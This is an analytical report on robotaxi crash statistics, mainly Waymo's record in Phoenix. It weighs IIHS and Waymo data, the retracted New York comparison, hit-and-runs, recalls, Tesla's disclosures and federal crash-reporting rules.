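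Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below its human benchmark. If impaired and distracted drivers covered 10% of human miles, they would have to account for about 84% of the vehicles in injury crashes for attentive drivers to have a rate as low as Waymo's. That is hard to believe, because the benchmark also counts the other car in a collision, whose driver was often sober and paying attention. Waymo's injury crash rate is therefore probably lower than that of attentive drivers too, though by less than 82%.

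### Taxi drivers and the New York comparison

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may be the most relevant comparison, since they do the same work as robotaxis on the same kinds of street. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be informative but says there are no public crash and mileage figures for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had the lower crash rate, but over only about a million miles.

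In July 2026, a transportation program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a comparison of Waymo with for-hire drivers in New York City. According to Open Plans' press release, *NEW STUDY*, Waymo's cars nationwide had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, but one and a half times as many crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The release also described the city's for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than the city's average driver.

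The second result, which drew the headlines, rested on very few crashes. According to City Journal, Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million driverless miles since 2020, while New York's for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025. The rates are 0.014 per million miles for Waymo and 0.009 for the for-hire fleet, a ratio of 1.5. The formula used earlier to compare cities gives an interval of about 0.4 to 5 for that ratio, so these figures cannot show which group was safer.

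In one of the three crashes, described in the newsletter article *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars. The collision killed a person in one of the cars, and that car bumped the Waymo. Without this crash, Waymo's rate would have been the same as the for-hire fleet's. Removing it would be wrong unless the New York count also left out crashes that the for-hire driver did not cause, but a ratio that depends on one such crash is weak evidence.

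The New York rate was suspiciously low in any case. Waymo's benchmarks put human drivers in its five cities at between 0.10 and 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles. For the New York rate to be correct, the city's for-hire drivers would have to be at least ten times safer than the average driver in Phoenix and about 40 times safer than the average in San Francisco. Missing crashes are a much more likely explanation for such a large difference than skill and experience, though those might account for some of it.

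The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, so it can no longer serve as evidence for or against robotaxis. An editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, by Nessen (2026) in Gothamist, quotes them as citing "data discrepancies" in the city's figures on serious for-hire crashes and in how its agencies define them. The page for the report, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, now calls Waymo's early safety record "encouraging". It still recommends that cities require a comparison with professional drivers before they license robotaxis, which is sensible if the cities first fix their own data.

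### Zipper's critique and deaths per mile

David Zipper, a transportation researcher at MIT, made a broader case against Waymo's safety claims in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer, told Zipper (2026) that he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis of the subject. That was in January, six months before the IIHS study, which answers part of Liu's objection but still depends on Waymo's mileage.

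Zipper also reports a calculation by Matthew Raifman, whose crash dashboard appeared earlier. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles. American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo appeared to do worse. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, and Raifman agreed that its cars had driven too few miles for a clear conclusion.

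The comparison also mixes units, setting the number of Waymo cars in fatal crashes against the number of people killed nationwide. Counting vehicles on both sides is fairer. In the IIHS data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of ordinary city streets, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 vehicles in fatal crashes over 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Waymo's apparent disadvantage disappears, but two crashes are too few to show an advantage. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, has estimated that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles.

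### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has a driver inside, but 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty. Of the 31 crashes involving an empty Waymo, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes (55%) involving an occupied one.

Trips without passengers noticeably lower Waymo's injury rate but do not explain most of its gap with human drivers. When crashes of unknown severity are counted as injury crashes for both groups, Waymo's rate was 75% lower than the human rate. If crashes involving empty Waymo cars had caused injuries as often as those involving occupied ones, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and its rate would still have been 66% lower than the human rate.

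This biases a comparison of driving skill, because two identical collisions can produce different results depending on whether someone was in the back seat. If the comparison is meant to measure harm on the road, however, it is a real benefit, because fewer people are injured. Teoh and colleagues accept both descriptions.

Koopman gives the example of a robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, so it averages 0.5 people inside. A taxi carrying passengers equally often also has a driver, so it averages 1.5. He would therefore expect the robotaxi to cause only a third as much harm to its occupants, even if it crashed just as often. Having fewer occupants doesn't reduce the harm to cyclists or people in other vehicles.

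Seat belt use could have the opposite effect. Liu suggests that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash more dangerous. In the IIHS data, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had at least one unbelted person. This sample is too small to show whether robotaxi passengers differ from ordinary taxi passengers in seat belt use.

### Empty miles and added traffic

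A person who drives to work covers only the distance to work, but a robotaxi also has to reach the passenger and later return to a depot. Crash rates per mile do not account for this extra driving, which makes nobody safer unless it replaces driving that would have happened anyway.

According to Open Plans, Waymo's cars in California drove 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. The retraction concerned the safety comparison, not these mileage figures. The California figure implies that 42% of Waymo's miles there were empty, not far from the 48% of crashed cars that were empty in the IIHS study.

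Robotaxis drive 1.71 miles for each mile of a passenger's journey, so Waymo's crash rate per mile of useful travel is an estimated 1.71 times its rate per mile driven. This higher rate is the one to compare with the rate for people driving themselves. Ride-hailing cars also drive empty, covering 1.49 miles for each mile of a passenger's journey, so the multiplier for a comparison with them is 1.71 divided by 1.49, or 1.15.

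| Waymo lower by | Per mile driven | Replacing private cars | Replacing ride-hailing cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, all cities (Waymo) | 82% | 69% | 79% |
| Injury crashes, Phoenix (Waymo) | 71% | 51% | 67% |
| Police-reportable crashes, all cities (IIHS) | 68% | 46% | 64% |

The table assumes that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as average drivers and that Waymo drives as many empty miles elsewhere as in California. It may drive fewer in Phoenix, where parking is generally easier than in San Francisco. Open Plans estimated that Waymo's cars in California spent 58% of their waiting time parked, and that empty driving would rise by 37% if they could park for only 33% of that time. Even with the California figure for empty miles, Waymo's cars still do much better, but their advantage over private cars in Phoenix shrinks from about 70% to 50%.

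Zipper's main concern is that robotaxis will lead people to travel more. In his example, automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%, so crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). People might take longer trips because they can work on the way, or switch from trains and buses, which are much safer than cars.

The arithmetic is correct, but 20% is far below the reductions measured for Waymo. If robotaxis did all the driving, the same 30% increase would leave total crashes 58% lower using the IIHS figure of 68%, and 77% lower using Waymo's figure for injury crashes. Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated cars greatly reduce total driving, although the California mileage does not show this so far. A company spokesman told Streetsblog USA (2026) that the share of Waymo's California driving done empty was falling as it used the fleet more efficiently.

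Zipper's argument is stronger when applied to the trips that robotaxis replace. A Waymo ride adds a car journey when the passenger would otherwise have taken a train instead of driving. If we assume that the alternatives to driving cause no crashes, Waymo reduces injury crashes only if at least 31% of its passenger miles replace private car travel. In Phoenix the share would have to be about 49%, because Waymo's injury crash rate there is closer to that of human drivers.

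Anthony Perez, a policy manager at Waymo, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that the company wants to move people out of their own cars. That goal is probably easier to meet in Phoenix, where most people already travel by car and fewer robotaxi trips are likely to replace a train ride or a walk.

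## Police records, investigations and recalls

Police files, investigations and recalls show how robotaxis fail, but not how often they fail compared with human drivers. The Phoenix-area police files, the most detailed of these records, show that drivers who collide with Waymo's cars often flee. They also provide a way to check the crash count that put Phoenix first in the IIHS study.

### Hit-and-runs around Phoenix

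The Phoenix Focal's *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) covers 88 crashes from September 2020 through December 2024 in Phoenix, Scottsdale, Chandler, Mesa and Tempe. In 43 of them (49%), the Waymo stayed and the other driver left, often after only minor damage. Per mile driven, Waymo's cars were in police-reported hit-and-runs 2.4 times as often as human drivers in Maricopa County.

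A follow-up story, The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026), calls the people who reviewed the records "local investigators". They may be reporters at Arizona's Family, a Phoenix television station, but this is unconfirmed. According to the azbikelaw blog post *What happens when a Waymo is at fault in a crash*, the station had asked the same five cities for lists of Waymo collisions and obtained the crash reports for those collisions. The station's May 2025 story drew on 71 reports.

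The 49% share overstates the problem. Waymo's cars cause few crashes themselves, so crashes that other people cause make up more of the total. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 18 hit-and-runs instead of 43, but those 18 would still have been 29% of its crashes. The share for human drivers in the area seems to be about 14%, a rough estimate based on the 2.4 ratio, Waymo's 28.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix and the IIHS crash rate for human drivers there.

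Waymo replied that it may report hit-and-runs to the police more consistently than the public does, rather than being in more of them. This could explain the whole difference, since the usual correction for unreported property-damage crashes would multiply the human count by 2.5, slightly more than the 2.4 ratio. But people may be more willing to call the police when the other driver has fled, and Waymo doesn't report all its crashes to the police either. The company did not say how many hit-and-runs it has recorded itself.

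Some drivers may leave because they don't know what to do. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, noted that a robotaxi has nobody to exchange insurance details with. After a minor crash in a Chandler parking lot in 2022, the driver at fault walked up to the Waymo with her license and registration, then left when she found no one to give them to. Waymo says drivers don't need to wait and can scan a code on the car's door or use its app. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for why drivers leave worse crashes. One of Waymo's roadside specialists told Phoenix police that many hit-and-runs involved "a good amount of damage".

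Cummings also suspects "phantom braking", in which an automated car brakes suddenly for something that isn't there. That could explain why people run into Waymo's cars, but not why they flee afterward, and she offered no evidence that it caused these crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were not rear-ended more often per mile than human-driven cars, which is the clearest evidence against phantom braking as a major cause.

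More recent crashes support the same conclusion. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported nationwide between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Only 13 involved a moving Waymo that was not yielding to anyone, where phantom braking would be a more likely cause.

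Waymo's video could show why these crashes happened, but police often don't get it. After a 2023 crash in Chandler, a passenger gave officers a photo of the fleeing vehicle's license plate. Police repeatedly asked Waymo for video, never received it and eventually let the case go inactive. Waymo, citing privacy, says it generally requires a warrant or court order before it releases video. A former prosecutor suggested, without evidence, that the company may want to limit its liability.

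### Checking the Phoenix crash count

The 88 police-reported crashes seem hard to reconcile with the IIHS study, which counted 31 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix. The police files include at least one crash with a safety driver and one in a parking lot, both of which the study would have excluded. But many reports held by city police also seem to be missing from Arizona's state database, the source of the human crash rate.

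Azbikelaw searched the state database for the crashes in Waymo's download file. The file listed 188 Arizona crashes through December 2024 and marked 61 as police-reported. Azbikelaw found only 28 of those 61 using the date, time and location. It also found two of the 127 crashes not marked as police-reported, but it did not search for all 127.

The next table shows each count divided by Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix and compares the resulting rate with the IIHS human rate of 4.63 crashes per million miles.

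| Waymo crashes included | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Lower than the human rate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the state database | 30 | 1.06 | 77% |
| Judged police-reportable by IIHS | 31 | 1.10 | 76% |
| Marked police-reported by Waymo, plus the two others | 63 | 2.23 | 52% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the Waymo and human crashes come from the same database. It closely matches the second row, which is good evidence that Teoh and colleagues judged the Phoenix crashes about right overall, even if they misjudged individual ones.

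The match could be partly due to chance. A search by hand will miss crashes that officers recorded with the wrong time or street, and each one would raise the figure in the first row. Arizona's $2,000 damage threshold may explain why some reports are missing, but Waymo's file listed an injury in four of the missing crashes. If all the missing reports were in the database, Waymo's advantage in Phoenix would be closer to 52%.

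The gap between city and state records could also affect the hit-and-run comparison. If the analysts took Waymo's crashes from city files and human crashes from the state database, they compared a more complete record with a less complete one. Only 46% of the crashes that Waymo marked as police-reported were found in the state data. Applying that share to the 43 hit-and-runs would leave about 20 and lower the ratio from 2.4 to 1.1.

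Police reports also record which driver the officer considered most at fault. Officers blamed the Waymo in 13% of the 71 reports, according to the Arizona's Family story quoted in the blog, but the blog's own text gives the figure as 18%. In the state database, they blamed it in 5 of 28 crashes. Waymo disputes two of those in its written accounts, saying another driver cut in front of its car just before the collision. If Waymo's cars and the other drivers were equally likely to be at fault, officers would have blamed the Waymo in about half of two-vehicle crashes.

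### Three crashes in the Phoenix area

On November 16, 2026, a crash involving two Waymos near 20th Street and Van Buren Street in Phoenix injured three people, one critically (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Both robotaxis were stopped, according to local coverage compiled in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. An oncoming car hit one of them at speed and pushed it into the other. The critically injured person was reportedly the driver of that car, and police said speed may have contributed.

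The November crash could noticeably change Phoenix's figures, even though neither Waymo seems to have been at fault. Through June 2026, Waymo had one serious-injury crash in 92.1 million miles there, a rate 90% below that of human drivers. If the November crash is counted once for each Waymo, the total becomes three, and the rate over the same mileage would be about 70% below the human rate. Miles driven since June will offset some of that increase.

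The earlier serious-injury crash in Phoenix's figures is probably the fatal one in Tempe on September 14, 2025, that Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes. Waymo said its empty car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

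A much less harmful crash is a clearer example of a Waymo driving badly. In May 2024, an empty Waymo drove into a telephone pole in an alley in central Phoenix, according to a police account reported in *Waymo vehicle crashes 1 week after federal investigation launched into accidents* (Hahne, 2024). Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. According to ABC15, crashes in the Phoenix area led Waymo to make two voluntary recalls in one year, apparently 2024.

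### The child struck near a school

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. First responders evaluated the child and did not report any injuries, according to Axios. NHTSA opened an investigation.

Waymo said its car braked as soon as it detected the child and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if both figures are right, the collision had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver.

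But the model assumes the human driver was already travelling at the Waymo's speed. A careful driver might have approached more slowly, with a school nearby and an SUV blocking the view. The same braking over the same distance lowers the square of a car's speed by roughly the same amount, in this case 17² minus 6², or 253. The square root of 253 is 15.9, so a car doing just under 16 mph at the same point, little more than 1 mph slower, could have stopped before reaching the child.

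The more important question for investigators is therefore whether the car should have been going 17 mph there, which Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver does not address. The crash happened outside Arizona, but any change to how the software approaches schools would matter in Phoenix too.

### Construction zones and the freeway pause

Waymo's best-documented repeated failure in 2026 was driving into closed parts of freeways. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June, after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Recalled automated cars can often be fixed by a software update, without a visit to a garage. Phoenix has one of Waymo's largest services, so the recall almost certainly included cars there.

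California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

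The nationwide pause also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, while service on ordinary streets continued. California's decision had no legal force in Arizona. The new incidents suggest that Waymo's changes after the June recall did not fully solve the problem.

By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

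Several cars entering the same closure shows how robotaxis with the same software may all make a mistake, such as misreading a barrier, that a human driver would make alone. Rare faults also occur regularly in a large fleet. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would appear about every two and a half weeks across the fleet, but only about once in 830 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

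Shared software has an advantage as well, because one successful update can correct the whole fleet. No recall can do that for human drivers.

### Hazards that the crash rates miss

On November 20, 2026, days after the freeway pause, a Waymo drove through police tape into a blocked Phoenix intersection. Remote staff then guided it out (Christiansen, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, 2026). Police were investigating a crash there, near 17th Avenue and Glendale Avenue (The Phoenix Focal, *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

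A more dangerous obstruction happened in Dallas after a natural gas explosion killed people at an apartment building. An empty Waymo blocked emergency crews until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Such a delay could lead to a death even if the car hits no one.

Most of these events do not change the published crash rates. The table shows how they fit the four outcomes on Waymo's safety page, which cover injuries and airbag deployments on surface streets.

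| Event | Collision? | Counts toward Waymo's published rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Van Buren Street crash | Yes | Yes, once the data reach November 2026 |
| Child struck near a school | Yes | Only if a report lists an injury |
| Telephone pole crash | Yes | Probably not, as nobody was hurt and the damage was minor |
| Freeway construction closures | No | No |
| Police tape in Phoenix | No | No |
| Blocked emergency crews in Dallas | No | No |

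Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from their comparisons, so freeway crashes, including those in construction zones, would not change the IIHS results or the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. The IIHS figures also stop in 2024, before any of the freeway incidents that led to the 2026 recall and pauses.

Crash rates measure collisions on ordinary streets, and they can be accurate even if robotaxis sometimes wait at blocked junctions or cross police tape. A robotaxi that does so may still be much less likely than a human driver to injure someone. But a low crash rate is poor evidence that robotaxis can handle closures and emergency scenes, which make up a tiny part of their driving.

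### Passengers' safety beyond collisions

A passenger can be in danger without a crash. On January 7, 2026, a rider scrambled out of a Waymo that had driven onto light-rail tracks near Central and Southern avenues in Phoenix, according to Hoodline's *Phoenix riders rattled as Waymo robotaxis stall drift into danger* (2026). Rail staff adjusted train operations around the stalled car. The event did not enter the crash data because no train hit the car and the rider escaped.

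Other Phoenix-area riders complained of cars that stalled, reversed abruptly or hesitated in active traffic lanes. Passengers have no driver who can explain the problem or move the car. Getting out may be sensible if the car is on railway tracks but dangerous if it is in the middle of a busy road.

These incidents are a good reason to measure more than collisions, but they don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous for passengers than ordinary taxis. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so even a very low failure rate will regularly produce alarming videos. Human taxi drivers also create risks that crash rates leave out, such as threatening or assaulting a passenger.

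Phoenix could measure some of these hazards itself. Waymo publishes its mileage there, so police and fire departments would only need to log each time one of its cars entered a closed scene or delayed a crew. Dividing that count by the mileage would give a rate. To compare that rate with the rate for human drivers, officers would have to log the same problems when people cause them.

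## Other robotaxi companies and the missing mileage data

ABC15's headline refers to robotaxis in general, but all the published crash rates for Phoenix are Waymo's. Companies must report crashes involving their automated vehicles to NHTSA, but not how many miles the vehicles drive or whether a human was supervising them. Tesla now voluntarily publishes some driverless mileage, but none from Phoenix. No published figure supports applying the Phoenix claim to Tesla, Zoox or any other company.

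### Crash counts without miles

Teoh and colleagues judged 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes to be police-reportable or possibly so, but had no mileage data to calculate crash rates. Cruise's cars were driverless in 41 of its crashes, including 32 in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25. Without knowing how far Cruise's cars drove, we can't tell whether its crash rate was also higher. The table shows what Cruise's rate would be at three hypothetical mileages, compared with the human rate in San Francisco for 2022 and 2023, which was 2.63 crashes per million miles.

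| Cruise's driverless miles in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.4 | 2.4 times as high |
| 12 million | 2.7 | About equal |
| 20 million | 1.6 | 39% lower |

The Zoox crashes are even harder to use because at least nine of the ten happened with a human driver on board. They would reveal little about Zoox's driverless service even if the company published its total mileage.

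Cruise had only one such driverless crash in Phoenix. That would match the human rate there if its cars had driven about 216,000 miles, but one crash is almost no evidence either way. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, in the Phoenix area. The Phoenix rates exclude this crash because the car wasn't a robotaxi and the crash predates the federal reports. It is still a reminder that one company's good safety record in a city doesn't carry over to other companies there.

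Companies' replies to criticism are also hard to assess without mileage data. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which may be true, but outsiders would need the mileage to check. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could let them change lanes without yielding.

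### Where the other companies operate

Tesla has had permission to test in Phoenix with safety drivers since September 2025, when the state accepted its self-certification, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona*. Two months later it received a statewide ride-hailing permit, which lets it charge passengers but not run driverless cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Gets Permit to Run as Transportation Network Company in Arizona* (2025). Tesla had also applied for a permit to test without a driver.

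In early 2026, Tesla planned to open in Phoenix and six other markets by midyear, TechSpot reported. By September, its service had reached six cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026). In early December, most of its robotaxis were still in those two states. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reported that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was running only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami next.

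Tesla's robotaxis operate with different levels of human supervision in different places. Tesla has carried passengers in parts of Austin without a safety monitor since January. In August, Nevada allowed it to operate 10 cars along the Las Vegas Strip and required "appropriate human supervision", according to Fortune (2026). Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area have had human drivers.

Zoox began driverless airport rides in Las Vegas in September (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). In November it started rides for its own employees in Atlanta, according to EVwire. Uber plans to launch a service with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro in the Bay Area first and then in Houston by mid-2027 (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). None of these launches is in Phoenix.

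### What Tesla has disclosed

For roughly Tesla's first year, outsiders had to estimate its mileage. In February, Fortune (2026) reported one calculation that divided 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles, giving 17.5 crashes per million miles. That was roughly four or eight times the human crash rate, depending on which human figure was used. Both comparisons were uncertain. If the cars had driven twice the estimated distance, their crash rate would have been half as high. Tesla had also redacted its crash descriptions, so outsiders couldn't separate minor bumps from serious crashes.

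Tesla had been the only operator to fully redact every crash narrative, marking them as confidential business information. In May it released all 17 it had filed. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the automation was not at fault in most of the crashes, though a few were worrying.

Tesla now publishes a weekly safety report that includes driverless mileage. It reported 438,000 miles in Austin with no safety monitor in the week ending October 18 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla's whole network drove 558,000 miles in its best week, less than Waymo drives each week in Phoenix alone.

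*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal reports and nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or roughly 12 crashes per million miles. This rate isn't comparable to the human rate of 3.48 that IIHS found in Austin, because the Tesla figure includes crashes that a human driver might never report. If seven of the 24 crashes were police-reportable, Tesla would roughly match the human rate. If four were, it would look clearly better, and if twelve were, much worse.

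Tesla's own figures look far more favorable. A machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), summarizes the company's first safety report, which covers about 3.1 million miles through October 18. According to the brief, the report lists no injuries or airbag deployments, while Tesla would expect human drivers to have nine injury crashes and four airbag crashes over that distance. But the federal reports include a driverless Tesla crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Either Tesla defines injuries more narrowly, or it left that crash out, or the brief is wrong.

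One injury crash instead of nine would still be a good result if Tesla's mileage and human benchmark are sound. The result would apply only to the places where Tesla drove those miles, which do not include Phoenix.

Other Tesla claims are too vague to use. In July the company announced "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), although the federal reports contain about three driverless crashes a month from May to July. On December 2 it announced 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether that included supervised driving. If all of those miles were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about 900,000 a week since the end of September, well above its best published week in mid-October. A fast-growing fleet could have done that, but the total may well include supervised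 miles.

The Cybercab had eight crashes in about its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without separate mileage figures for the Cybercab, the count cannot show whether it crashes more often than Tesla's other robotaxis.

### How the 2025 rule change affects comparisons

After June 16, 2025, the amended Standing General Order no longer required companies to report most crashes with no injuries and damage of $1,000 or less. A company's reported crash rate could therefore have fallen even if its cars drove the same way as before.

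The IIHS data suggest how large the effect could be. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. If a threshold had removed every crash that the researchers judged too minor for a police report, 64 would have remained, or 1.3 per million miles. The real drop is probably smaller, because sensor repairs can cost enough to put even a minor crash over the threshold.

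Part of the steep fall in Waymo's Los Angeles crash rate between 2023 and 2026 may therefore come from the new reporting rule, if the dashboard behind those figures relies on federal reports. Injury and airbag crashes are more reliable for comparing years because companies had to report them before and after the change.

The amendment also complicates comparisons between companies. Tesla's reported robotaxi crashes all date from July 2025 or later, so they fall under the narrower rule. Its rate of 12 crashes per million miles is higher than Waymo's earlier 7.4, even though Tesla was required to report fewer minor crashes. This suggests that Tesla's cars have crashed more often than Waymo's did in their early years, but the Waymo count excludes the kinds of incident that the IIHS researchers discarded, about a quarter of the total. Removing a quarter of Tesla's crashes would lower its rate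 to 9 per million miles, and chance could then explain the difference.

The new threshold brings federal reports closer to police records but doesn't correct for underreporting by human drivers, who risk less than a company does by not reporting a crash.

### The changes IIHS requested

In April 2026, three months before publishing its study, IIHS answered a request from NHTSA for comments on its crash reporting. Its main proposals were:

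| Requested change | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage by location for each fleet | Nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private |
| One up-to-date record per crash | Removing duplicates by hand is slow and prone to errors |
| No fully redacted narratives and fewer partial redactions | Missing details make it hard to judge how serious a crash was |
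| The injury scale that police use | The federal categories may not match those in police records |
| The level of automation in use just before impact | Reports show only whether automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash |
| Separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance | One code covers both steering a car from afar and advising it |
| Standard codes for damage and crash type | Researchers have to work out both from vague narratives |

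Mileage matters most, because without it the other changes would improve crash counts but not produce crash rates. The later study includes a request that companies separate driverless from supervised miles, but the letter does not. Tesla's claim of 10 million miles shows why that separation is necessary. Even with it, monthly citywide totals would be too coarse for Waymo's location weighting, which needs mileage for much smaller areas.

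The police injury scale, KABCO, runs from K for a death to O for no injury. If companies used it in the federal reports and applied it as police officers do, serious-injury crashes would be easier to compare for every company, without separate requests for police reports.

It matters who was driving in Tesla's crashes, because remote employees were controlling the cars in some of them. In July 2025, a remote employee took control of a car that would not move forward and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Six months later, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, and Motorhead has since counted five in all. Tesla told NHTSA that its automation was engaged in all five, and two of the reports mention the remote driver only in the narrative.

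Tests of the software should exclude crashes that happen while a person is driving remotely, but a crash rate for the taxi service should include them because passengers are at risk whoever is steering. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote staff take over, so researchers can't calculate a separate crash rate for remote driving. None of more than 2,700 Waymo and Zoox crash reports describes a person driving remotely at the time of the crash.

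Crash reports are often partly redacted, even for companies that disclose a lot. A federal report on a July 2026 crash in Las Vegas, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, omits the day and the road names. IIHS questioned the need to hide road names, since other crash databases include them. Waymo releases dates and locations in its own download files, so the redactions hide little about its crashes.

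### Objections and state rules

NHTSA is not known to have replied to the proposals. When IIHS released the study in July, its president, David Harkey, said the existing system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

No company is known to have objected publicly to the list either, but the likely objections are trade secrets and cost. Tesla cited confidentiality when it redacted its crash narratives, but later published them. Waymo already releases far more detailed mileage data, so monthly citywide totals would be unlikely to reveal much to a competitor.

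IIHS argues that its proposals could reduce the overall reporting burden. Companies would fill in more fields for each crash, but they would report fewer crashes if the threshold matched the one at which human drivers report crashes to the police. NHTSA could still use a shorter form to collect reports of minor incidents, which help it find defects.

Since 2014, California has required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes with any amount of property damage, and its utilities regulator has collected mileage from robotaxi companies. Researchers can use these reports to calculate crash rates for San Francisco and Los Angeles, but not for Phoenix.

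Arizona relies on companies to certify themselves. According to ABC15, Tesla's certification covered traffic law, trained operators, registration, licensing and insurance. ABC15 mentions no requirement to report mileage. If Tesla starts a driverless service in Phoenix, researchers probably won't be able to calculate its crash rate there unless the company chooses to publish its Phoenix mileage.
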